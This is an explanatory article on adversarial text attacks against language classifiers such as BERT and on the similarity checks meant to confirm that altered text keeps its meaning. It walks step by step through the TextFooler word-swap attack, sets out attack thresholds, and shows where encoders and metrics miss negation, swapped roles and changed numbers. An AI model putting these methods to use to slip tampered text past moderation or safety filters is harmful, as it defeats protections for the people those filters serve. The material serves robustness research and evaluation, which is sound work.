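# Semantic consistency checks against adversarial text: how well automated filters and human judges detect changed meaning

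## Adversarial text and the test of unchanged meaning

Adversarial text is text that someone has deliberately altered to make a language system give a wrong output. The alteration is often small, such as a few swapped words or misspellings, and the system is often a classifier, which sorts texts under labels such as "positive review" and "negative review". Calling the output wrong assumes that the altered text still means roughly what the original meant. A semantic consistency check is any test of that assumption, whether by a machine or a person.

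One film review shows why attacks on text classifiers need a check for changed meaning. The original sentence praises a film whose makers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". An attack program replaced three words, so that the makers deliver "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier's rating changed from positive to negative. By the program's rules, the attack succeeded. But a person would probably also call the new sentence negative, to the extent that it makes sense, so it is hard to see what the classifier got wrong. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the pair as an example of an attack that changed the meaning. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which describes a software library for running such attacks, has a clearer example of a classifier's mistake. When "Perfect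 performance by the actor" becomes "Spotless performance by the actor", the rating changes from positive to negative even though the sentence is still praise.

### An attack as a search under constraints

The idea of an adversarial input came from image recognition, where an attacker can change the pixels of a picture so slightly that nobody sees a difference. But two different strings of words are always distinguishable, so an attack on text needs a different standard for what has to stay the same.

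Morris and colleagues treat the attack as a search. Given a system F and an original text x that F handles correctly, the attacker looks for an altered text x′ that meets a goal G(F, x′) and satisfies a list of constraints C₁(x, x′), C₂(x, x′) and so on, each a yes-or-no test on the pair. The goal may be to make F give any wrong label, or one particular wrong label. Against a translation system, it may be to produce a translation in which every word has changed.

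Their constraints fall into four categories, which they illustrate with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" A constraint on meaning rules out "a winter's day". A constraint on grammar rules out "Shall I compares thee", although the meaning is still clear. A constraint on overlap limits how many characters the attacker may change, which rules out a version full of stray symbols and digits, with "5umm3r's" for "summer's". The last constraint, non-suspicion, requires that the altered text look untouched. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" fails this test because it keeps the meaning and the grammar but doesn't sound like Shakespeare.

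Few attackers need all four. Someone who rewrites a stolen paper to get it past a plagiarism checker has to keep it grammatical. Someone who uploads a pirated document can ignore suspicion, because the people downloading it know it has been altered and don't mind. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) reports a search for a real product whose attackers would be limited to indistinguishable changes, which found no compelling example. An attacker who can't succeed with a subtle change may succeed with a cruder one, or may start from a different text altogether. A spammer, for example, wants a message that sells something and gets delivered, and doesn't need to stay close to the first draft.

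### The word-swap attack, step by step

The motorbike sentence came from TextFooler, a program that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) built in *Is BERT Really Robust?* as a simple baseline for attacks on text classifiers. BERT, one of the systems they attacked, is a language model. The attacker doesn't need to know how the classifier works inside. It only needs to send queries, each of which submits a text and returns the classifier's label and its confidence in that label.

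1. **Rank the words.** The program deletes each word in turn, queries the classifier with what remains, and records how far confidence in the correct label falls. If the deletion flips the label outright, the program adds the rise in confidence for the new label to the score. It then sorts the words by score and drops function words such as "the" and "when", since replacing those tends to wreck the grammar.
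2. **List candidate replacements.** For the top-ranked word, the program collects up to 50 near-synonyms. It finds them with word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words, and measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Candidates need a cosine above 0.7.
3. **Filter them.** Candidates of a different part of speech go first. The program then puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and hands the old and new sentences to a sentence encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into one vector. If the cosine between the two sentence vectors falls below a threshold, the candidate is out.
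4. **Query the classifier** with the survivors. If any of them flips the label, the program keeps the one with the highest sentence similarity and stops.
5. **Repeat.** If none does, the program keeps the swap that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word. When the words run out, the attack has failed.

The semantic check is the second half of step 3. In TextFooler's pseudocode, it comes after the candidates are listed and before the classifier is queried, so the classifier never receives a text that fails the check. It also breaks ties in step 4. A less strict check, with a lower similarity threshold, gives the search more texts to try, as do a longer synonym list and a lower cutoff for single words. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a longer synonym list makes the candidates more varied but less similar to the original.

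In the prose description of TextFooler, the check compares each candidate sentence with the original, but in the pseudocode it compares the candidate with the version altered so far. If the pseudocode is right, ten swaps could each pass as a small change while together taking the sentence far from its original meaning.

An attack can also query the target before checking whether the meaning has changed. In *SECA*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) attack chatbots by rewording the questions put to them. One language model proposes rewordings, and a stronger, more expensive one checks them. To save money, they first measure how well each rewording works as an attack and send the checker only those that beat the current best. A rewording must still pass the check to count as a success.

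### False acceptance and false rejection

Most of these checks are themselves language models of some kind, so they can fail in the same ways as the systems under attack. Morris (2020) gives an example in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*. The attacked system judges whether one text entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. Given "Two bearded men sit side by side", the system correctly found that "Two men are sitting down" follows. The attack changed the second sentence to "Two women are standing down", and the system switched its answer to "contradiction". The sentence encoder used as the check scored the two versions as similar enough to pass.

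The attack records this as a failure of the entailment system, but the system handled both sentences correctly. The error was a false acceptance by the check, which passed a text whose meaning had changed. Morris calls such a text a second-order adversarial example.

A false rejection is the opposite error, where the check blocks a text whose meaning is intact. This error is hard to notice during an attack because the search drops the candidate and tries another. If no other candidate works, the attacked system appears more robust than it is.

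When a check compares a score with a threshold, adjusting the threshold cannot reduce both false acceptances and false rejections. Raising it shrinks the set of accepted texts, so false acceptances can only fall and false rejections can only rise. Reducing both requires a better scoring method.

### Cleaning results and guarding a system

Some of the altered texts that an attack program produces no longer mean what they should, so researchers use checks to remove them before reporting a success rate or publishing a test set. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) did this for *Adversarial GLUE*, a collection of altered texts for testing language models. They first applied automatic filters. For word-level attacks, they discarded any text in which more than 15% of the words had changed. For sentence-level attacks, they kept the texts with the highest similarity scores. Human annotators then labelled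 the remaining texts, and an example counted as good if at least four out of five annotators agreed on the original label.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), which concerns Tibetan, annotators see the original and altered texts together and score the altered one from 1 to 5, based on how similar the two are in appearance and meaning. Only texts that every annotator scores 4 or 5 enter the test set.

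Cleaning is the easier job. The researchers made the altered texts themselves, so they have every original, and nobody is waiting for the answer.

A check can also guard a running system against tampered text, sometimes without access to the original. A party to a contract can compare the version the other party returns with the copy on file, but a moderation system that receives a stranger's comment has nothing to compare it with. *ExplainableGuard* (2025) describes a defence for cases without an original, in which a language model looks for suspicious words in the incoming text, repairs them and explains the repair. In one case, the model corrected "gurl" to "girl" and explained the misspelling as a likely attempt to get around a child-safety filter. In another, it removed a stray "unfortunately" from the end of a positive statement. It also flagged "hate" in the last sentence of a text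 as a substitution meant to invert the sentiment. This last repair is worrying because the writer may have meant "hate", and the text alone may not show whether they did.

A filter's errors have different consequences when it is used to clean attack results than when it is used to guard a system. When researchers clean attack results, a false acceptance leads them to count a mistake the attacked system didn't make, and a false rejection hides a real weakness. When the filter guards a system, a false acceptance lets tampered text through, and a false rejection blocks text from someone who did nothing wrong.

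### Keeping the label and keeping the meaning

The annotators of Wang and colleagues labelled the altered texts. Strictly speaking, that tests whether the label survived, and the meaning is another matter.

The literature defines adversarial text either by unchanged meaning or by an unchanged correct label. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), which attacks language models that classify texts without task-specific training, requires the altered sentence to preserve the original meaning. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, use the label. They assume an oracle O that always gives the true label. An altered text x′ fools the classifier f in the usual way if O(x′) = O(x) while f(x′) ≠ f(x), meaning that the correct label is the same but the classifier's answer has changed. They call such texts fickle. They call a text obstinate in the reverse case, where a small change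 alters the correct label but the classifier's answer stays the same. "Valid", as applied to altered texts, usually means that the original's correct label still applies.

Most of the time the two definitions agree, because a text that means the same thing deserves the same label. But it is easy to find cases where the meaning changes and the label doesn't. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) take a tweet to an airline from someone who misses a flight in San Jose and change the city to Denver. The tweet now makes a different claim, but its sentiment is the same. In another task, detecting duplicate questions, the same sort of edit does change the label. "How many people are there in England?" and "What is the population of England?" are duplicates, but replacing "England" with "Turkey" in the second question makes them different questions.

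Conversely, an edit can change a passage's correct label without changing its meaning. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" makes the original label wrong. The example is a bit contrived, and such cases are probably rare outside tasks that concern style.

Some attacks change a text's meaning without changing the correct answer. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested programs that answer questions about a paragraph. One paragraph says that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in that game. They added a sentence about a Jeff Dean who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". A strict test of unchanged meaning would reject the new paragraph because it contains added information.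 Jia and Liang count it as valid because a human would still judge "Elway" to be the correct answer. They added sentences instead of paraphrasing because most edits to a sentence change its meaning, which makes good paraphrases hard to produce automatically.

A check built for one purpose may therefore do badly at the other. *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation* (2022) warns that an altered text can satisfy a similarity constraint even though people would give it a different label, and adds a separate filter for the label. For each class, such as positive or negative reviews, a language model tuned to that class estimates how likely the replacement phrase is. The filter keeps the phrase only if it is more likely in the original class than in the others by a set margin.

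### Similar wording and equivalent meaning

A small edit is more likely to change the meaning of a question put to a chatbot than that of a film review, because a single character can change the right answer. Liang and colleagues start with the question "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?", to which the answer is 12. Changing the equation to 24 = 3p changes the answer to 8, although the two questions are very similar by any ordinary standard. "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" shares much less wording with the original but asks the same thing.

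Similarity comes in degrees, but an attack on a chatbot needs equivalence, which a pair of texts either has or lacks. Two texts are usually defined as equivalent if each entails the other. Entailment in one direction isn't enough. "Two bearded men are sitting" entails "two men are sitting", but the second statement leaves out the beards. Liang and colleagues have their checker confirm that the original and reworded questions entail each other, that the rewording adds no information and omits nothing essential, and that the meaning and the correct answer are unchanged. A rewording has to meet all of these criteria, which overlap a good deal. To make the task easier, they also give the checker the correct answer to the original question, which a filter on incoming text would rarely have.

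*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) applies the same two-way definition to questions put to systems that answer from supplied documents. A language model judges each direction. Some of the attacks generate thousands of candidate questions, and judging them all would take too much computation, so those searches use a similarity score that needs less computation, with a threshold. The authors apply the strict test at the end, when they count successful attacks. This test can remove a changed meaning such as 24 = 3p that passed the threshold, but it cannot recover an equivalent rewording that the similarity score rejected.

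## Similarity scores for words and sentences

A similarity score estimates how close two texts are in meaning, and attacks can compute it quickly enough to check thousands of candidates. Attacks such as TextFooler use one score to compare the original word with its replacement and another to compare the two sentences.

### Word vectors and the problem of opposites

A program learns word vectors from a large collection of text and gives similar lists of numbers, often a few hundred long, to words that turn up in similar surroundings. The cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v is

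cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom divides out their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

"Hot" and "cold" score well above −1 because the program learns only from the words around them, and people use both about weather, water and soup. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), which describes a large graph of Turkish synonyms, explains that such opposites can look as similar as real synonyms, and so can members of one category, such as "cat" and "dog". This is a serious weakness in a filter meant to catch attacks on a classifier of film reviews, because replacing "good" with "bad" changes the correct label but may still produce a high score.

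Counter-fitting corrects existing word vectors, such as the widely used GloVe set, by using lists of known synonyms and antonyms to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. TextFooler takes its candidate replacements from counter-fitted vectors. Words in the same category can still end up close together, and this shows in TextFooler's output. In one news item, it changed "arthritis patients in Singapore" to "bursitis patients in Malaysia".

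### Sentence encoders, windows and thresholds

A word similarity score does not account for the surrounding sentence, so most attacks add a sentence encoder as a second check, usually the Universal Sentence Encoder (2018).

Many attacks give the encoder only a 15-word window, made up of the swapped word and the seven words on each side, and compare that window before and after the swap. A single swap makes up a larger share of 15 words than of a 200-word review, so the window makes the check more sensitive to it. But the check ignores everything outside the window.

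*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) lists the settings of the best-known attacks. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) gives the settings for four of the same attacks. The table combines the two lists.

| Attack | Source of replacement words | Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Text compared |
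|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | synonyms in WordNet, a lexical database | none | none | – |
| TextFooler | 50 nearest word vectors | 0.5 | 0.878 | 15-word window |
| BAE | predictions by BERT | none | 0.936 | 15-word window |
| BERT-Attack | 48 predictions by BERT | none | 0.2 to 0.7 | whole text |
| CLARE | predictions by a smaller relative of BERT | none | 0.7 | 15-word window |
| A2T | 20 nearest word vectors, or predictions by BERT | 0.8 | 0.9 | 15-word window |

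Jin and colleagues give TextFooler's word threshold as 0.7, but both lists have 0.5, a looser setting. TextFooler's 0.878 is a cosine similarity converted from the official value of 0.841, which is an angular similarity (1 minus the angle divided by 180 degrees). An angular similarity of 0.841 means an angle of 28.6 degrees, whose cosine is 0.878. For BERT-Attack, Hauser and colleagues used 0.2, while Chiang and Lee found values that varied by dataset, up to 0.7. A2T uses a different sentence encoder from the rest, and two encoders can give quite different scores to the same pair of sentences, so its 0.9 isn't necessarily stricter than TextFooler's 0.878.

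The programs also differ in which texts they compare. According to Chiang and Lee, TextFooler compares each new version with the original, but BAE compares it with the version from the previous step, so small changes can add up undetected no matter how high its threshold is.

PWWS has no similarity check at all. Its designers rely on WordNet to supply words that mean the same.

### How many candidates are synonyms?

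WordNet groups synonyms by sense, and most common words have several senses. Chiang and Lee give the example of a film review that reads "I highly recommend it". Here "recommend" means to express a good opinion of something, and its only WordNet synonym in that sense is "commend". "Urge" and "advocate" are its synonyms in another sense, to push for something. PWWS puts the synonyms from both senses in one list, so "I highly urge it" is a legitimate candidate, although nobody would write it about a film.

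Chiang and Lee measured how often replacement words kept the sense of the original in 4,140 news items that PWWS had altered, successfully fooling a BERT classifier that sorts news into four topics. They used a standard software package to assign a sense to each replaced word in its original sentence, then looked up whether the replacement belonged to that sense. Of 26,600 swaps, 5,398, or about 20%, matched the sense, while 20,055, or 75%, were synonyms of the word in a different sense. Another 3.8% only changed the form of the word, for example from a verb to a noun. In one mismatch, "Around the world" became "Around the cosmos". In another, a scientist who had analysed a politician's "blood" now analysed his "lineage".

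A breakdown in their appendix of the same attack on a BERT classifier also totals 26,600 swaps, but only 16.2% of them are in the matching group. For three other types of classifier, the share is between 15.7% and 16.8%. The discrepancy doesn't matter much for the argument, since on either count at least three quarters of the replacements fall outside the right sense.

The other ways of finding candidates did worse on this test. Chiang and Lee took the words that TextFooler had replaced in the same news collection and used each of three methods to list 30 candidates per word. The first method took the nearest neighbours among counter-fitted word vectors, the second hid the word and had BERT fill the gap, and the third left the word in place and took BERT's top predictions for that position. They then sorted the candidates by type, and the averages per list of 30 were as follows.

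| Method | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, wrong sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest word vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Even the best method offered a synonym in the right sense for only about one word in five. The "everything else" column lists "gambling" and "toys" among the nearest vectors for "Sets" in the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight", and "google" and "baltimore" among BERT's suggestions for "Private" with the word hidden. TextFooler changed the headline to "Second Privy Remit Set Lanza Timeline for Hummanitarian Spaceflight" and, further down, changed a "manned rocket" to a "desolate bomb". The program counted the item as a success, so these swaps had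 passed both of its similarity thresholds.

The counts use WordNet as the standard, which probably makes the lists look worse than they are. WordNet's group for the right sense is often tiny. "Recommend" has a single alternative, so no method could have found more than one right-sense synonym for it among 30 candidates. A word outside the group can also be a reasonable replacement, and Chiang and Lee did not ask people to rate the words under "everything else". They argue that a word that isn't even a listed synonym is unlikely to preserve the meaning, and their samples mostly support this. The counts can also make a list look better than it is, because a listed synonym may not fit the words next to it.

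Assigning senses automatically is another weak point. When the software picks the wrong sense of a word, it counts good synonyms as wrong-sense ones and wrong-sense synonyms as good ones. Chiang and Lee don't report how often this happens. The split between right and wrong senses is therefore less certain than the finding that few candidates are synonyms in any sense. Even when synonyms in any sense are counted, the three methods offer only 1.23, 0.44 and 0.72 per list.

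### What a threshold on word similarity filters out

Unsuitable candidate words would do no harm if the checks removed them. Chiang and Lee tested whether word similarity can do this by treating the threshold as a detector. The detector receives a mixture of true synonyms (those that fit the sense of the original word) and one kind of unsuitable word, and accepts every word whose similarity to the original is above the threshold.

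Precision is the share of accepted words that are true synonyms, and recall is the share of true synonyms that the detector accepts. A high threshold usually gives good precision and poor recall, while a lower one improves recall but reduces precision. The area under the curve of precision against recall, plotted for every possible threshold, summarizes the detector's performance in one number. The area is 1 if some threshold accepts all the true synonyms and nothing else. A detector that guesses gets about 0.5 when half the words are true synonyms.

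| Unsuitable words mixed with the true synonyms | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|
| Synonyms in a wrong sense | 0.627 |
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Inflected or derived forms of the same word | 0.433 |
| Random frequent words | 0.900 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |

The figure for antonyms is the best in the table. Counter-fitting should improve this figure in particular, because it is designed to separate synonyms from antonyms. This result may not hold for antonyms missing from the word lists used in counter-fitting. Random words are also fairly easy to remove.

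No similarity threshold can reliably remove wrong-sense synonyms, because an ordinary word vector covers all senses of a word at once. "Recommend" has the same vector in a film review as in a travel warning, so its similarity to "urge" is the same in both, even though "urge" is a suitable replacement in only one.

The figure for inflected forms is below 0.5, which means that the similarity score wrongly ranks them above true synonyms. For example, "recommends" is closer to "recommend" than "commend" is. Raising the threshold therefore removes true synonyms first and leaves the inflected forms, which keep the meaning but usually break the grammar. An attack with very strict thresholds mostly makes these inflection swaps.

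The table also applies only to attacks that have a word threshold. BAE and BERT-Attack don't have one. They take their candidates from BERT, and these sometimes include antonyms, because words like "good" and "bad" fit equally well in most contexts where either could appear. In these attacks, the sentence encoder has to reject the antonyms.

### One to ten swaps

Chiang and Lee tested the sentence encoder on news items that TextFooler had altered. For each item, they started from the original text and replaced the words at the positions TextFooler had changed, one at a time in random order. They always used the same kind of replacement within a sequence: right-sense synonyms, wrong-sense synonyms, other forms of the word, antonyms, random frequent words or random rare words. After each of the first ten swaps, they computed the cosine similarity between the original and altered text in the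 15-word window around the latest change. Ten swaps is realistic, since TextFooler changes about 9 words in a 39-word news item.

The scores fell as the number of swaps grew, whatever kind of word was swapped in. If the encoder measured meaning, the scores would stay high for right-sense synonyms and drop quickly for antonyms and random words. Instead, antonyms scored close to synonyms, and right-sense and wrong-sense synonyms scored the same. Inflected forms scored highest. Even with random frequent words, the average stayed at roughly 0.80 or above, while Chiang and Lee put the thresholds of practical attacks at around 0.85 or lower.

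Averages also overstate how well the encoder distinguishes valid swaps from invalid ones. For a given number of swaps, the scores overlap so much across the different kinds of word that no threshold would separate valid from invalid, even where the averages differ. Comparing whole texts instead of windows raised all the scores but still did not separate the two groups.

The uncertainty about word senses affects this experiment less. It makes the comparison between right and wrong senses somewhat doubtful, but we can tell without WordNet that a random word changes a sentence's meaning.

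Chiang and Lee repeated the test with other encoders. Two small models trained on sentence pairs with human similarity ratings did somewhat better at telling antonyms from synonyms, though the one built on DistilBERT still failed on word senses. That model now carries a warning that its vectors are of low quality. The strongest general encoder in a popular software collection, all-mpnet-base-v2, did no better than the Universal Sentence Encoder, so an encoder's overall quality is evidently a poor guide to how well it works as a filter.

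The scores have some value. When Hauser and colleagues had crowd workers rate individual swaps, those with higher word and sentence scores were more likely to be judged valid. But this tendency is far from enough for a filter to decide single cases.

### Why one wrong word hardly moves the score

A toy example with invented numbers shows how such scores can arise. Suppose an encoder averages the vectors of the words in a sentence. The sentence has 16 words, and their vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another.

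Replacing one word with an unrelated one, whose vector is perpendicular to all the others, leaves the two sentences with 15 vectors in common. The dot product of the two sums is therefore 15. Each sum has length √16 = 4, so the cosine is 15 / (4 × 4) = 15/16, or 0.94. (Dividing by 16 to get the averages changes the lengths but not the angle.) The result would be the same whether the replaced word was "summer" or "guilty".

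A careful rewording of the original sentence might keep eight words and replace the other eight with words of similar meaning. If each replacement has a similarity of 0.6 to the word it replaces and 0 to every other word, the dot product is 8 × 1 + 8 × 0.6 = 12.8, and the cosine is 12.8/16 = 0.80.

A check with a threshold of 0.85 accepts the sentence with the unrelated word and rejects the faithful rewording. Moving the threshold can't correct both errors, because the faithful rewording has the lower score.

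The general rule for this toy encoder is short. If k of n words change, and each new word has similarity s to the old one, then

cosine = 1 − (k/n) × (1 − s)

The score depends on how many words change and how far each one moves, but not on how much each word matters to the sentence. An unrelated word also has less effect in a longer text. It lowers the score by 0.06 in a text of 16 words and by 0.005 in a text of 200.

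Two other edits change the meaning but score even higher. Inserting "not" adds a seventeenth vector and leaves the other sixteen unchanged, so the cosine is 4/√17 = 0.97. "The snake bites the tiger" and "the tiger bites the snake" score exactly 1 because an average doesn't depend on word order.

Real encoders are more sophisticated than the toy encoder. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which pass each word's vector through many layers. In each layer, the surrounding words change the vector, so "not" can alter the vector of the verb next to it, and "tiger" can get different vectors depending on whether it bites or is bitten. After the last layer, the encoder combines the word vectors into one, often by averaging them. Some encoders instead use the vector of the last word or symbol, which can carry information from everything before it. Training also moves the vectors of paraphrases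 closer together and those of unrelated sentences further apart. Experiments are needed to show whether all this fixes the toy encoder's faults, and many have been done since Chiang and Lee's.

### Negation and antonyms in current encoders

*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) describes a test close to the toy example. The test starts from a sentence and a paraphrase of it. A parser turns the sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, a rule makes one change to the graph, and a generator turns the changed graph back into a sentence. For the original "But you need to get somebody like Warren to do it", the altered sentence has "don't need" and the paraphrase is "You should find someone similar to Warren to handle it". An encoder passes if it scores the paraphrase as more similar to the original than the altered sentence is, even though the altered sentence shares far more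 words with the original.

Over 29 encoders, the altered sentence scored at least as high as the paraphrase in these shares of cases:

| Change to the sentence | Encoder misled |
|---|---|
| A word replaced by its antonym | 31% |
| Negation added | 29% |
| Two roles exchanged, such as biter and bitten | 21% |
| A detail deleted | 10% |
| A word replaced by a more general one | 9% |

Unlike the toy encoder, encoders of this generation usually got negation and antonyms right, but they failed nearly a third of the time. The best model, sentence-t5-large, did well on every kind of change, while a few others passed 40% or fewer of the negation cases.

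The choice of paraphrases affected the results as much as the changes in meaning did. Li and colleagues used one set whose paraphrases share most of their words with the original, with an average overlap of 0.9, and another with an overlap of 0.4. On a combined measure with a maximum of 1, many models scored above 0.90 with the first set. With the second, the best model reached 0.80 and most stayed below 0.70. Thorough rewording lowers the similarity scores from real encoders, as it did in the toy example.

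*Sentence Smith* ranks two scores, which is easier than what a filter has to do. A filter must judge one altered text against a fixed threshold, without a faithful paraphrase for comparison. An encoder could score every paraphrase above its altered counterpart and still score both above a threshold of 0.85.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example where the ranking and the threshold both fail. A 44-word sentence about grants says that additional funding "may be available". A second version has "may very well be available", and the SONAR encoder gives the pair a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the two raises the score to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose encoders fail a similar simple test that uses one faithful and one negated version of a sentence.

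*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes the high similarity scores of pairs like "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" to learning meaning from surrounding words, which also gives "hot" and "cold" similar word vectors. To correct this, the paper proposes further training on triples of sentences written by a large language model.

Recent results suggest progress on negation. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) extended the *Sentence Smith* method to more than 275 languages and tested encoders with fewer than 600 million parameters. Negation was the easiest change to detect on all three datasets. Antonyms, exchanged roles and more general words were harder to detect, with little difference among them.

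*ALEE* uses different models and a different comparison from *Sentence Smith*, so its results don't establish that encoders have learned negation in a year. In *ALEE*, the encoder has to match a sentence in, say, German to one of two English sentences, the correct translation or an altered one. Neither English sentence shares many words with the German one, so the altered sentence loses the advantage of word overlap that it had in *Sentence Smith*. A filter for adversarial text faces the older, harder comparison in *Sentence Smith*, because a word-swap attack leaves most of the original wording in place.

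Michail and colleagues also measured the effect of length by changing one sentence and leaving the text around it alone. Accuracy fell by 9.4% from single sentences to texts of several sentences and by 15.4% from single sentences to paragraphs. In another dataset, the drop from sentence to paragraph was 16.0%. The toy formula predicts such a decline, since one change weighs less in a longer text. This is a reason for filters to use windows.

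### Names, roles and numbers

The clearest improvement is in detecting swapped names. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested two large recent encoders, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B. Each test case has an original, a paraphrase and a distractor that shares much of the original's wording but has a different meaning. The model succeeds if it scores the original and the paraphrase as more similar to each other than either is to the distractor. Both encoders were nearly perfect on a dataset where the distractor differs mainly by a name or another entity. Language models not trained for similarity did worse on the same cases, so the training evidently helps.

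On a second dataset, the distractors change objects, attributes or relations in a description. The encoders performed well when the main object changed, but much worse when only a colour or size was different, or when two things exchanged places or roles. Rizwan and colleagues suspect that training rewards the easiest signal, which is often a conspicuous difference in who or what the sentence is about. A high-quality encoder may now detect an attacker's change from "Denver" to "Boston", but the attacker can still change "the red car behind the truck" to "the red truck behind the car" while reducing the similarity score only slightly.

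Encoders have hardly improved at capturing numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested whether 13 encoders capture numerical details in text and found an average accuracy of 0.54, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Encoders built on large language models averaged 0.56, about five percentage points higher than older encoders. The format of the number made a larger difference. Accuracy was 0.62 for decimals such as 0.5 and no better than guessing for four-digit whole numbers.

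A likely reason is that encoders treat numbers as strings of characters. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, compared 24 encoders on lengths, weights, volumes and times. Both models they discuss in detail rate "2.5 meters" as more similar to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". The average encoder gave the nearer of two quantities the higher score 68% of the time and the best one 75%, against 50% for guessing. In a test on random numbers, difference in spelling predicted the similarity scores better than difference in value for 19 of the 24 models. Reweighting the entries of the vectors to bring out any hidden information about size improved the results only slightly.

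A filter that relies on similarity scores may miss a dose changed from 2.5 to 7.5, because the score can stay high. It may also reject "nine liters" as a replacement for "9 liters", because the score can drop even though the meaning is the same.

Opitz and Michail found no systematic gain from older to newer models either. The encoder all-mpnet-base-v2, which Chiang and Lee found unsuitable as a filter in 2022, came third of the 24, ahead of all three sizes of the much newer Qwen3 encoder. Li and colleagues also single it out as robust across all of their changes. Part of the improvement since the Universal Sentence Encoder therefore came several years ago.

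The hardest recent test removes the help that encoders get from shared wording. In *Computation Over Geometry*, Deng (2026) used sentence pairs that share nearly all their words; some are paraphrases, and others differ in meaning because of word order. Deng selected the pairs so that both groups had the same amount of overlap. The measure is the probability that a random paraphrase pair scores higher than a random non-paraphrase pair, so guessing would give 0.5. The 19 public encoders tested typically scored between 0.55 and 0.65, and the best scored 0.70. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 0.61, so size didn't help. The work is a preprint by an independent researcher, but the result fits with what Rizwan and colleagues found for exchanged roles.

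Encoders can learn this distinction. Deng trained three small ones on pairs of the same type, and they then scored between 0.87 and 0.93. But the training made them worse at judging general similarity, which is what people want an encoder for. They recognised duplicate questions less well, with one model falling from 0.83 to 0.69, and their correlation with human similarity ratings dropped from almost 0.9 to about 0.6. Deng got better results, without retraining the underlying model, by using language models that processed both sentences together instead of comparing separate vectors. With a simple classifier applied to the result, they reached 0.90 to 0.96 on this kind of pair.

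## Learned metrics, entailment tests and language-model judges

An encoder compresses each text into one vector before the texts are compared, so a small but important difference can be lost. Stronger checks compare the two texts directly. Some match them word by word or learn from human ratings, others test whether each text entails the other, and the newest use a language model to judge whether the meaning is the same.

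### BERTScore and BLEURT

BERTScore, published in 2020, uses BERT to give each word a vector that depends on the words around it. For every word in the altered text, it finds the most similar word in the original and takes the cosine of the two vectors. The average of these cosines is the precision. The same procedure from the original's side gives the recall, and the usual score combines the two:

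F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An invented sentence in the altered text should lower precision, because its words have no good match in the original. A deleted sentence should lower recall, because its words have no good match in the altered text. A swapped word lowers both scores less, since the other words still have close matches and even a word with the opposite meaning tends to have a similar vector.

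*From Insight to Exploit* gives an extreme example in which one sentence calls a project "a complete success, exceeding all expectations" and the other calls it "a complete failure, falling short of all expectations". BERTScore gives the pair a precision of 0.97, a recall of 0.96 and an F1 of 0.96. It does worse on this pair than the older Universal Sentence Encoder, which gives a score of 0.82, low enough for TextFooler's threshold of 0.878 to reject the pair.

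The paper contrasts this with a spam message whose altered version got an F1 of only 0.83. The original tells the recipient to call a number about a customer service announcement. The altered version says that the company has updated its billing, mentions a subscription that began on 1 February, and asks the recipient to call the same number to confirm some details. The low score is appropriate for a test of unchanged meaning, because the billing update and the subscription are new claims. The paper instead treats it as a fault of the metric, because the new message serves the spammer just as well. The success and failure sentences are much better evidence against BERTScore.

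Unlike BERTScore, BLEURT, also from 2020, uses human judgements of meaning. Its developers took a model from the same family as BERTScore's and trained it further on sentence pairs with human ratings, mostly machine translations paired with reference translations. BLEURT takes both texts together and returns a single number, usually between 0 and 1. In principle, such a metric can learn that adding "not" matters more than adding "very". A possible weakness is that the raters judged quality on a scale, so a translation with one wrong name could still be rated highly.

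### BLEURT against human verdicts

A competition in 2024 put BLEURT scores next to human verdicts on the same kind of attack. Six teams attacked classifiers that detect misinformation, in five domains and against three classifiers in each. Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*, explain how the organisers ranked the teams. Each altered text received a BODEGA score, the product of three numbers:

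BODEGA = confusion × meaning × characters

Confusion is 1 if the classifier's label changed and 0 if it didn't. Meaning is the BLEURT score. The character term is 1 minus the ratio of single-character edits to the length of the longer text.

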